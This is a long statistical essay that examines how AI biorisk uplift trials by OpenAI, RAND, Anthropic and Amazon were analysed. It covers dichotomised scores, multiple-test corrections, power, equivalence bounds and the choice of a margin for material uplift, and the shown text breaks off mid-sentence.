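Counting high scores discards most of what the graders recorded. With a cut-off of 8, a rise from 7 to 8 counts in full but a rise from 3 to 7 doesn't register. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, criticise the same practice in medical research, where people just either side of a cut-off are treated as very different when they are very similar. They estimate that splitting a variable at its median loses as much power as throwing away a third of the data. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* gives a matching figure, finding that a trial needs about 60% more people even with the best possible cut-off.

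Both figures follow from one formula. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect is modest, the share of the information that survives a cut is

φ² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the proportion of people above the cut and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. At the median, p is 0.5 and φ is 0.399, so about 64% survives. The share falls as the cut moves away from the middle. In Marcus's example, five of the 50 experts were above the cut, so p is 0.1, φ is 0.175 and only 34% survives. Those 25 experts in each arm told OpenAI about as much as eight or nine would have if it had compared their full scores.

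On the same bell curve, a fourfold increase in the proportion above a fixed cut, from 4% to 16%, corresponds to a rise of about 0.76 standard deviations in the average. Detecting that by comparing average scores would take about 22 people in each arm, which is fewer than OpenAI had, while counting high scores would take 70 or 75 in each arm. Real scores from such a strict marking scheme probably didn't follow a bell curve closely, so these numbers are only a guide.

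*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, warns that noisy yes-or-no data can produce an apparent null result even when the underlying effect is large. One of its examples is a claim, based on data from 3,000 births, that attractive parents have more daughters. Detecting any plausible difference would have taken about 100 times as many births.

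OpenAI's choice of question is easier to defend than its choice of test. Altman and Royston object to cut-offs partly because the thing being measured usually has no real dividing line. A laboratory procedure arguably does have one, since it either works or fails. But OpenAI regarded only a 10 as success in principle, and chose 8 as the cut-off because scores close to 10 also seemed worrying. Marcus called the cut-off arbitrary and pointed out that nobody knows how a score in a five-hour exercise relates to what a group could do with more time and some trial and error.

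OpenAI published results for several cut-offs, which avoided the risk of reporting only the most striking one. Cut-offs of 7 and 8 gave similar results, while on four of the five tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for those cut-offs to be useful. OpenAI also counted the tasks on which each person reached the cut-off. These totals recover some of the information lost by using a cut-off, because they can range from 0 to 5. The experts with GPT-4 had higher totals at both 7 and 8, with effects OpenAI called "moderately large", but the differences were not significant. With 25 people in each arm, the observed difference must be at least 0.47 standard deviations to be significant in a one-sided t-test, even with no correction for multiple tests.

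## Did OpenAI's correction for multiple tests hide an effect?

The power calculations for OpenAI's trial assumed a significance threshold of 0.05, but OpenAI used a much stricter threshold because it was running many tests. Marcus argued that this correction had led OpenAI to underreport a real risk. His main evidence was OpenAI's own footnote that total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone.

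### Fifty tests at once

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for every measure, on every task, in both cohorts. It doesn't give the total, but five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/50, or 0.001. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so 50 tests at 0.001 have at most a 5% chance of producing one, however the tests are related. None of OpenAI's differences passed the corrected threshold. OpenAI then repeated the comparisons with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks instead of averages, and again found nothing significant.

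This protection costs a lot of power. At a threshold of 0.05, the test in one cohort had a 55% chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation. That effect is 1.768 standard errors above zero, so at a threshold of 0.001 the power is only

1 − Φ(3.090 − 1.768) = 9%

An exact calculation with the t-distribution gives 54% and 8%. The minimum detectable effect rises from 0.70 to 1.11 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, a trial needs about 50 people in each arm at the first threshold and 124 at the second.

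Testing each task separately reduces power further, because scores on one task vary more than averages over five. If the tasks were equally variable and any two had a correlation of 0.5, an improvement of 0.5 standard deviations in the average would be 0.39 standard deviations on a single task. A test of one task at a significance threshold of 0.001 would detect that improvement about 4% of the time.

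### What the footnote reveals

The one-sentence footnote gives no p-value. OpenAI attached it to a passage about the gains of both experts and students, but it refers only to "this difference", without specifying the cohort. A news report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* took it to mean that GPT-4 had given all participants a significant advantage. Walsh wrote more broadly that "the results" would have been significant without the correction. The footnote covers only total accuracy, and OpenAI didn't say the same about completeness, the other measures or any single task.

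The footnote almost certainly refers either to the experts or to both cohorts together, not to the students alone. For the students' gain of 0.25 points to be significant at 0.05, the standard error would have to be below 0.15 points and the standard deviation of their average scores below about 0.5. That would be remarkably little variation among 50 people on a 10-point scale.

If it refers to the experts, the two statements put limits on the missing p-value. It was below 0.05, because the difference would have been significant without the correction, and above the corrected threshold, because OpenAI reported it as non-significant. If that threshold was 0.001, the experts' gain was between 1.68 and 3.27 standard errors, or a standardised effect of between 0.47 and 0.92. By the usual convention, that is a medium to large effect.

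Within this range, the evidence for an effect could be weak (a p-value of 0.049) or fairly strong (0.002). For example, if the standard deviation of the experts' average scores was 1.5 points, their gain of 0.88 had a p-value of about 0.02.

OpenAI published downloadable data with its report, which should be enough to calculate the exact figure. Marcus relied on the footnote instead, and nobody seems to have published a reanalysis.

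### One question or many?

Marcus described the Bonferroni correction as a guard against fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever looks interesting. He argued that OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that this required only a single t-test on all the accuracy scores combined, with no correction. He thought OpenAI had probably made an innocent mistake, the reverse of p-hacking (trying many analyses until one is significant).

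He has a good case for treating accuracy as the main outcome. OpenAI listed it first, and its headline conclusion was about "biological threat creation accuracy". Correcting for 50 tests treats accuracy as no more important than whether students found one particular task difficult. A company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has little reason to set a stricter threshold for accuracy just because it also measured how long participants took.

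But OpenAI's report doesn't mention a preregistered plan, a public record of the intended analysis made before the data came in. Without one, choosing total accuracy is also a decision made after seeing the results. The trial had ten possible headline results, from five measures in each of two cohorts. If GPT-4 had no effect and the ten were independent, someone who tested each at 0.05 and reported the best would have a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns researchers against exploring new metrics when the original ones give null results. If they do change the main outcome, it asks them to report both analyses, which OpenAI's footnote does minimally.

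Focusing on accuracy was natural, but focusing on the experts was less so. Marcus needed to see both sets of results to conclude that the students were not much of a worry and that experts "really do seem to be helped". A reader who accepts the focus on accuracy but wants to look at each cohort separately should correct for two tests.

The table shows how much the threshold for significance depends on the number of questions. The last column gives the largest standard deviation at which the experts' gain of 0.88 points would still be significant.

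| What counts as a test | Number of tests | Threshold | Power for a true effect of 0.5 | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' total accuracy only | 1 | 0.05 | 55% | 1.9 |
| Total accuracy in each cohort | 2 | 0.025 | 42% | 1.5 |
| All five measures in each cohort | 10 | 0.005 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Every measure, task and cohort | 50 | 0.001 | 9% | 1.0 |

If the footnote refers to the experts, their standard deviation was between about 1.0 and 1.9 points. The result would then be significant in the first row and not significant in the last. It could be either in the two middle rows, which are arguably the most reasonable.

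Combining the cohorts wouldn't necessarily help. The average gain of all 100 participants was about 0.57 points. If the standard deviation was 1.9 in both cohorts, the p-value for this gain is about 0.07. For any standard deviation the cohorts share, the combined gain is about 9% fewer standard errors from zero than the experts' gain alone, because adding the students lowers the average gain by a larger proportion than it lowers the standard error.

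### How much the direction of the results adds

Marcus's one-in-32 figure does not account for the correlation between the experts' five tasks. An academic friend of his made a similar argument about both cohorts. Nine of the ten comparisons went the same way, so the friend predicted that a combined analysis would show a "massively significant main effect."

Ten fair coins would land at least nine heads about 1% of the time, but correlation between tasks changes this figure too. With a correlation of 0.5 and no real effect, the model arm is equally likely to lead on any number of tasks from zero to five in each cohort. Only three of the 36 equally likely combinations add up to nine or ten, so the chance is one in 12, or about 8%. The real correlation could be higher or lower, but the 1% figure would be right only if the tasks were almost unrelated.

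The friend's prediction also fits poorly with OpenAI's tests. If the effect on experts' total accuracy had been massively significant, it would have passed even the corrected threshold. The friend had in mind an analysis of covariance, which adjusts scores for something known about each participant beforehand, such as previous experience. This can make a test more sensitive, but adjusting for a characteristic that has a correlation of 0.5 with the scores would reduce the standard error by only about 13%. That could make a borderline result moderately strong, but not overwhelming.

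### Would another method have found an effect?

The simplest alternative is to choose one primary outcome before the trial and treat all others as secondary. *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance*, a guide to interpreting medical trials, argues that researchers should be required to define a primary outcome and rank the others in advance. The primary outcome can be a composite, such as average accuracy over five tasks, as long as the researchers fix its weights beforehand. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

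Relying on a single outcome is risky, though. In the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the preregistered primary outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the sequence, so the main test had little power. OpenAI would have faced a similar problem if it had chosen perfect scores as its primary outcome.

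Statisticians often recommend the Holm procedure as an improvement on Bonferroni. As *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* explains, the procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with progressively easier thresholds. With 50 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one fails. Holm always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni. It would have changed nothing for OpenAI, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's and no p-value passed that step.

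Holm's advantage over Bonferroni appears only when some results are already strong. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* compared several corrections in simulated trials with up to four outcomes, each with about 80% power before correction. With four uncorrelated outcomes, power for each outcome fell to 62% under Bonferroni and 73% under Holm. With a correlation of 0.8 between outcomes, it fell to 62% under Bonferroni and 70% under Holm.

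The same simulations included stepdown minP, a method that accounts for correlation by working out how small the smallest p-value would tend to be by chance when the outcomes are correlated. With four outcomes and a correlation of 0.8, its power was 74%. This partly supports Marcus, who said Bonferroni suits uncorrelated tests. Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be when tests are correlated, but a moderate correlation makes little difference. For five tests with a correlation of 0.5, allowing for the correlation relaxes the threshold only from 0.010 to about 0.013, so most of the power OpenAI lost came from running so many tests.

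A multivariate test replaces the separate tests with one. Hotelling's T², the standard version for two groups, tests whether the arms differ in any way across all five tasks, and it needs no correction because it produces a single p-value. But it is poorly suited to testing for uplift because it tests equally for every possible pattern of differences, including one where the model helps on two tasks and hurts on three. If GPT-4 raised all five scores equally and the average by 0.5 standard deviations, Hotelling's test on one cohort would detect the effect about 21% of the time, compared with 55% for the one-sided test of the average. Hotelling's test does better when a model helps with one task and has no effect on the others.

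A hierarchical model estimates the effect on every task together and pulls each estimate towards their average, so the estimate for a task with little data draws on results from the others. A separate term for each participant accounts for able people tending to do well on everything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* used such a model after its primary result came out null. In the raw data, people with a language model completed the three-task sequence 0.79 times as often as people without one (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The hierarchical model's estimate was 1.32, with a much narrower interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate moved from slight harm to slight benefit because the other tasks favoured the language model. How far to trust it depends on whether the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on another. The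 researchers also chose the hierarchical model after the trial.

OpenAI would have gained less from a hierarchical model. Nearly everyone finished all five tasks, so no task was short of data, and the estimated average effect would have been close to the one found by simply averaging the scores. The main benefit would have been steadier estimates for individual tasks. Readers would still have had to decide how much evidence to require for the average effect.

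At most, the published results show that total accuracy was "not significant" because OpenAI counted it as one of dozens of tests. There is no sign that the correction hid an effect in the students' scores or the other measures. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that Bonferroni can hide real risks in uplift studies and recommends publishing both raw and corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. If OpenAI had done that for total accuracy, readers could have chosen their own threshold.

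## Do the results show that the models made no difference?

Doctors compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested they needed 1,800. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, point out that the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting a difference large enough to matter. The trial's 95% confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

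The same mistake can hide a treatment that works. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, only five gave significant results. When researchers analysed the trials together, they found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say that doctors took a long time to recognise the drugs' value because of the null results.

This misreading is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied only on a non-significant result. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers make this mistake.

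It matters more when the question is whether something is dangerous. Altman and Bland thought it was usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is evidence for it, but doubted that a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing about a possible threat to public health. One of their examples in 1995 was whether people could catch BSE from cows. The following year, the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people.

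Marcus went further in criticising OpenAI, writing that "You can't prove a null hypothesis", only reject it if the data are clear enough. This is true of the hypothesis that GPT-4 has exactly no effect, because no trial could distinguish zero from a thousandth of a point. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide for medical researchers, allows one exception, which is to test the entire population and find a difference of exactly zero. But people worried about biological weapons only need the effect to be too small to matter, and a trial can provide evidence for that.

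### Testing for a negligible effect

In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and check whether the data contradict this assumption. For back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre scale, researchers have used a margin of 9 millimetres, the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal".

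The usual method is the two one-sided tests procedure, described by Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the margin from the observed difference and divide by the standard error. A result far enough below zero rejects effects as large as the margin.
2. Add the margin to the observed difference and divide by the standard error. A result far enough above zero rejects equally large effects in the other direction.
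3. If both tests are significant at 0.05, conclude that the true effect lies between the two margins.

The two museum trials illustrate this. Both gave null results with a standard error of 0.5 points. Suppose the smallest difference worth caring about (the margin) is 1.4 points. In the trial with an observed difference of 0.2 points, the two test statistics are (0.2 − 1.4)/0.5 = −2.4 and (0.2 + 1.4)/0.5 = 3.2. Both are beyond the threshold of ±1.645, so the chatbot's effect is smaller than the margin. In the trial with a difference of 0.9 points, the first statistic is only −1.0 (p = 0.16), so the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the margin.

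A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer. If the interval lies entirely between the two margins, both tests are significant. The level is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

Drug regulators use this procedure when a company wants to sell a generic version of an existing medicine. According to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, the company typically gives both versions to between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers and compares the drug concentrations in their blood. A small or careless study produces a wide interval, which makes approval less likely. Under an ordinary significance test, such a study would help the company because it would be less likely to find a difference.

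Schuirmann compared the procedure with an older one, the power approach. Researchers using that approach tested for a difference at the 0.05 level and, if they found none, checked that the trial had an estimated power of 80% to detect a difference that mattered. The first museum trial would pass because its result was null and it had 80% power to detect an effect of 1.4 points, but its 90% interval extends to 0.9 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.72 points.

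A safety trial needs only half of the procedure. If a chatbot makes attackers' plans worse, nobody has to prove that it makes them only slightly worse. The organisers can drop the second test and ask only whether the uplift is smaller than the margin, which Lakens calls a test for inferiority. The equivalent calculation gives an upper bound:

upper bound = observed difference + t × standard error

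Here t is the one-sided threshold at 0.05, and the data rule out any uplift above the bound. If the true uplift were equal to the margin, a trial would wrongly rule it out 5% of the time.

Lakens illustrates the method with a psychology experiment in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgments. The original experiment had 21 people in each group and found a standardised effect of 0.81. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 points on a 7-point scale. The replicators had set their margin at 0.38 points, an effect the original experiment would have had a 33% chance of detecting. They could rule out an effect that large in either direction (the larger of the two p-values was 0.004). A null result can be informative, then, if the sample is large enough and the researchers choose a margin.

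RAND and OpenAI chose no margin in advance. Anyone who picks one now already knows the results and could choose a value that makes the models look safe or dangerous. It is fairer to calculate the bounds first and consider the choice of margin separately.

### Bounds for RAND's trial

RAND's cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without one, with a standard error of 0.457. For 9.5 degrees of freedom, the one-sided threshold is 1.82, so

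upper bound = −0.223 + 1.82 × 0.457 = 0.61 points

The trial therefore rules out an average uplift of 1 point (p = 0.012) but not one of half a point (p = 0.07). The two-sided 95% interval, which uses a stricter threshold, runs from −1.25 to +0.80 points.

This bound is more reassuring than the power calculation, which showed that the trial had only an even chance of detecting a true uplift of 1 point. The bound also reflects the observed difference, which slightly favoured the internet-only cells. If the cells with a model had instead scored 0.2 points higher than the internet-only cells, with the same spread, the bound would have been just over 1 point.

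RAND's data do not pass the full two-sided procedure with margins of 1 point, because they do not rule out that the models made plans more than a point worse (p = 0.06). With margins of half a point, no result could have passed, because the 90% interval is about 1.7 points wide and would have had to fit within a range of 1 point. Lakens warns that small samples can leave an equivalence test with no power.

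The bound depends on the method, but not by much:

| Comparison with the internet alone | Observed difference | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, Welch's test | −0.22 | +0.61 |
| Both models, assuming equal spreads | −0.22 | +0.77 |
| Both models, matched by scenario | −0.22 | +0.66 |
| Both models, permutation test | −0.22 | +0.59 |
| LLM A only, Welch's test | +0.12 | +1.57 |
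| LLM B only, Welch's test | −0.56 | +0.29 |

The matched analysis in the table subtracts each scenario's internet-only score from the average of its two model scores. The four differences are −0.79, −0.15, −0.77 and +0.81, and their mean has a standard error of 0.37. That is smaller than before, but four differences leave only three degrees of freedom, which raises the threshold and widens the two-sided 95% interval to between −1.41 and +0.97.

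The permutation test can also bound the uplift. To test an uplift of 1 point, one subtracts a point from every cell that had a model. If the models really added a point to every plan, any remaining difference between the groups would come from the random draw. Only three of the 81 possible draws make the models look as unhelpful as they did in the real trial, so the p-value is 3/81, or 0.037. For an uplift of half a point, seven draws do, and the p-value is 0.086.

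With only twelve scores, one odd plan might be responsible for the result. Repeating Welch's test with each cell left out in turn gives bounds between about 0.3 and 0.9 points, all below 1 point.

The result for LLM A is much less reassuring. An increase of 1.57 points, the upper bound, would raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 5.1, slightly above the score RAND describes as a plan with "several modest flaws". The upper bound for the combined comparison is lower partly because LLM B did badly and partly because eight cells give a steadier average than four. Someone deciding whether language models are dangerous should consider the most helpful model rather than the average of the two.

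Even the figure of 1.57 assumes bell-shaped scores. The permutation test for LLM A alone cannot rule out any uplift, however large, at the 0.05 level, because its p-value cannot fall below 0.0625. The two ratings behind the viability score don't rule out a large uplift either, since the upper bounds for LLM A are about 1.8 points for biological feasibility and 1.9 for operational feasibility.

All of these bounds apply to averages. If a model added 2 points to the plans of one team in four and nothing to the others, the average uplift would be half a point. RAND's trial can't rule out an average uplift of that size, even for the two models combined.

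Mouton and colleagues wrote that they didn't quantify how far attack planning lies beyond language models' abilities, "only that it does". The scores support a narrower claim, that the two models together did not raise the average plan's score by as much as a point under the trial's conditions.

### Bounds for OpenAI's trial

"No difference" may be the wrong description of the result for the experts' accuracy. If OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts, their gain of 0.88 points was significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, so the lower end of the 90% interval would be above zero. Because the interval is symmetrical around 0.88, its upper end would then be below 1.76.

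The earlier limits on the p-value narrow this further. If the result also missed a corrected threshold of 0.001, the upper end is at least 1.33 points. On this reading, OpenAI's data suggest that the research-only GPT-4 helped experts and do not rule out a gain of 1.3 points out of 10.

If the footnote refers to all participants combined, the average gain was about 0.57 points, with a 90% interval from zero to about 1.13 points. That would also be evidence of an effect.

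OpenAI called the uplift "at most" mild based on the average gains, which are estimates, not upper bounds. For experts, the upper bound could be almost twice the estimated gain.

The students' results are closer to a true null, but how much they rule out depends on the spread of their scores, which OpenAI doesn't report in the text. With 25 people in each arm, the upper bound is the observed gain plus 0.474 times the standard deviation. These are the bounds, in points out of 10, for three possible standard deviations:

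| Standard deviation | Students' accuracy | Students' completeness | Experts' completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Ruling out a 1-point gain in accuracy would require the students' standard deviation to be below about 1.6, which is plausible for an average over five tasks. Ruling out a half-point gain would require it to be below about 0.5, which is not plausible. The bounds also apply only to the standard GPT-4 that the students used.

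Counting high scores limits the possible effect even less. On the task that Marcus singled out, 16% of experts with the model and 4% of those without it scored at least 8. The upper bound on the increase is more than 25 percentage points, no tighter than in the bleeding trial.

OpenAI's 50 tests would also have a different effect in this kind of analysis. To claim that its model adds less than the margin on every measure, a developer has to pass a separate test at 0.05 for each one, with no Bonferroni correction needed. If the uplift on even one measure is as large as the margin, that measure has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole claim does too. Adding measures makes the claim harder to support, whereas a Bonferroni correction for more measures makes a null result easier to get. Similarly, to claim that neither of its two models added as much as the margin, RAND would have had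 to use the bound for LLM A.

### How far should a null result move belief?

A null result is still some evidence against an effect, even when it rules nothing out. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an effect of a particular size and a 50% chance that it has none. If the effect is real, the chance of a null result is one minus the power. If there is no effect, it is 95% for a test at the 0.05 level. Bayes' theorem then gives

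P(effect given a null) = P × (1 − power) / [P × (1 − power) + (1 − P) × 0.95]

where P is the probability before the trial. If the power was 50%, the reader's belief in the effect should fall from 50% to about 34%. If it was 80%, belief should fall to about 17%.

Two people can read the same null result correctly and still disagree, because what they should conclude depends as much on their starting belief as on the trial. Someone who was 80% sure of the effect should still be 68% sure after a null result with 50% power, and 46% sure after one with 80% power. Someone who started at 20% should fall to 12% or 5%, respectively.

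A null result is 0.95/(1 − power) times as likely without the effect as with it. Halsey explains that multiplying the odds of no effect before a trial by such a ratio, called a Bayes factor, gives the odds afterwards, and relays a suggestion that 3 is moderate evidence for no effect and 10 is strong. The ratio is 1.9 for a null with 50% power and 4.75 for one with 80% power. To reach 10, a trial needs about 90% power. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from a leading medical journal and found that the evidence for no effect was strong on average but highly variable, and generally stronger in larger samples.

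Reporting a result only as "not significant" also discards information. In RAND's trial, any observed difference between about −1.03 and +1.03 points would have been not significant. The actual difference, −0.22, is less compatible with a large uplift than +0.9 would have been. A likelihood ratio takes this into account by comparing how probable the actual difference is if there is no uplift with how probable it is if there is an uplift of a stated size. The table shows how someone who initially gives each hypothesis a 50% chance should change their belief.

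| True average uplift | RAND's power | Belief after hearing "not significant" | Belief after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 17% | 47% | 25% |
| 1.0 point | 50% | 34% | 6% |
| 1.5 points | 84% | 14% | 1% |

The scores are about 17 times more likely if the two models made no difference on average than if they added a point. Halsey cites a benchmark on which a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong. The ratio is only 3 for an uplift of half a point and 1.4 for 0.2 points, so RAND's trial can barely distinguish a small uplift from none. For LLM A alone, the ratio is 2.3 even for a full point. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that LLM A adds a full point should still think there is a 30% chance.

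These calculations compare only two possibilities at a time. Most people consider a range of effects possible, and ruling out the large ones should raise the probability they give to small effects as well as to no effect.

OpenAI's correction for multiple tests makes its null result much less informative. At a threshold of 0.001, a test in one cohort had about a 9% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. A null result was nearly certain whether or not the effect existed, so it should lower belief in the effect only from 50% to 48%.

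The footnote is stronger evidence than the null result. If the experts' p-value was between 0.001 and 0.05, a result in that range had a 46% chance of occurring with an effect of half a standard deviation and a 4.9% chance with no effect. Readers who had considered the two equally likely should then put the probability of the effect at about 90%. Those who suspect that OpenAI mentioned total accuracy because it looked striking should raise their estimate by less, but lowering it would be hard to justify.

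## How much uplift would have mattered, and how large a trial could rule it out?

RAND's scores rule out an average uplift of 1 point but not one of half a point. How reassuring that is depends on whether half a point would make an attack more likely to succeed, which can't be determined from the scores. The margin, meaning the smallest uplift that would matter, has to be based on a judgement from outside the trial about how better plans turn into harm. If it were set at whatever effect the trial could detect, smaller trials would have larger margins. The margin would be 0.70 standard deviations with 25 people in each arm and 1.11 with ten.

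OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous, and that the level would probably change as the technology for turning online information into physical threats became easier to get. It set a cut-off of 8 out of 10 for a worrying answer, but did not say how large an increase in the number of such answers would be worrying. RAND's descriptions of the scores give some idea of what the points mean, but RAND did not say how large an increase would matter either.

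*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* now recommends that researchers set a threshold for practical significance before they analyse the data, and state the minimum detectable effect alongside it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its tasks represent real-world tasks. Researchers could then register what they expect different results to imply about the world.

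### Four kinds of margin

The simplest margin is a number of points on the examiners' scale. Back pain researchers can ask patients how large a change they notice, but for attack plans, experts have to judge how much a point would help an attacker. Points are still a better starting place than standard deviations, whose size in points depends on who takes part. Half a standard deviation might be 1 point in a mixed group and half a point in a more uniform one, even though a point would help an attacker equally in both cases.

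A margin can also be an increase in the share of people who reach a dangerous level, which suits threats where only the best plans matter.

Uplift can also be expressed as a ratio of success rates. Ratios translate easily into risk, because doubling the success rate doubles the harm if the number of attempts stays the same. But a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 20% to 100% are both fivefold, and few people would find them equally alarming.

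The most ambitious approach works backwards from expected harm:

added harm per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm from one success

This puts the margin in units that people care about, but each term on the right is very uncertain. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses the general problem of converting capability evaluations into risk assessments. The historical record offers little help. Gupta and colleagues, who ran a large uplift trial for Amazon, consulted a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. None caused 100 or more casualties, so they based their ceiling for that outcome on the four plots that caused ten or more casualties.

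### Small increases in a rare catastrophe

A very small uplift can look important when measured by expected harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, which is 1,000 expected deaths a year. A model that made the attack 10% more likely would raise the annual chance only from 0.10% to 0.11%, but it would add 100 expected deaths a year.

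No realistic trial could rule out a 10% relative increase in success on a task that few people complete. One in 25 of OpenAI's experts succeeded without a model on the task Marcus singled out. From that 4% baseline, a 10% relative increase is 0.4 percentage points, and ruling it out with 80% power would take about 30,000 people in each arm.

The usual reply is that scores on a written plan are only loosely related to real attacks. OpenAI noted that bioterrorism has remained rare even though a quick search turns up a lot of dangerous information, so the main obstacles are probably other things, such as getting access to laboratories and expertise. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, is one reason AI uplift in biology is hard to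 quantify.

This is a good reason to distrust any precise conversion from points to deaths, but planning uplift could still be harmful. Suppose an attack requires both a sound plan, which 10% of attackers can write, and laboratory work that 1% can complete. If the two abilities are independent, an attacker's chance of success is 1 in 1,000. A model that doubles the share of attackers with a sound plan then doubles the chance of success, however hard the laboratory work is. But the chance wouldn't rise if the few people who can do the laboratory work could already write a sound plan. A trial of planning alone can't distinguish these cases, and experts disagree about them. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

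### What developers have counted as material

Anthropic published numerical limits for uplift in its 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan, with or without a model, and graders scored the plans as percentages. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. A result between those limits would fit neither category.

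The upper limit turned out to be unreachable because the internet-only group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have been only four times as high. Anthropic also gave the limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also unreachable, because 25% plus 80 percentage points exceeds 100%.

The lower limit, 2.8, was the one that mattered for Opus 4, whose ratio was 2.53. Anthropic considered this too close to the limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of those safeguards as "precautionary and provisional". The statistics support this caution. Anthropic reports both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points. Even if those figures are standard deviations, which is the most favourable reading,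 the upper bound on the ratio with nine people in each group is about 3.5, above the limit.

Amazon's criteria, published in 2026, require both statistical significance and a meaningful size. Under the rule that Gupta and colleagues set out, a model provides material uplift if at least one metric meets two conditions:

1. The difference is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
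2. The average rises by at least 10% of the metric's range.

The metric has to meet both conditions in two separate comparisons. One is between people who used the model from the start to write their plans and people who wrote theirs without it. The other is between plans before and after people revised them with the model's help.

A model that fails to meet this rule for declaring uplift may still provide a good deal of it. The size condition applies to the observed difference, so if a model's true effect were exactly 10% of the range, the observed difference would fall short about half the time, even in a very large trial. Because the metric has to pass in both comparisons, it would meet the rule only a quarter to a half of the time. Using many metrics gives the model more chances to meet the rule but also makes the Bonferroni correction stricter.

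A threshold set as a fixed share of the range also works poorly for small probabilities. Some of Amazon's metrics are experts' estimates, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that part of a plan would succeed. A rise from 1% to 10% would not count as material because it is only 9 percentage points, but it is a tenfold increase, twice the ratio that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk.

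Amazon's 10% margin is still useful for the 2024 trials because Amazon chose it for a different study. It equals 0.8 points on RAND's scale of 1 to 9 and 0.9 points on OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10. RAND's upper bound for the two models combined was 0.61 points, so by this standard the trial rules out a material average uplift (p = 0.025). It doesn't rule one out for LLM A alone, where the upper bound was 1.57 points. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points in accuracy, almost exactly the margin, and their results can't rule out a material uplift either.

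Anthropic has since moved away from numerical limits. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 emphasises thresholds that rule a danger in or out less than an overall assessment of risk. For novel weapons, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a threshold based on whether a model could replace the highly specialised experts a well-resourced team would need. Someone would have to express that threshold as a number before a trial could test it.

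### The cost of missing a real effect

OpenAI worried more about false negatives than about false positives, yet its significance threshold made false negatives very likely. Loosening the threshold is the easiest way to gain power. With 25 people in each arm and a true effect of half a standard deviation, raising the one-sided threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 increases power from about 55% to 82%. But a model that gives no uplift would then produce a false positive in one trial out of five instead of one in twenty.

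Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose the true effect is either zero or half a standard deviation, and the two seem equally likely before the trial. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is the one for which

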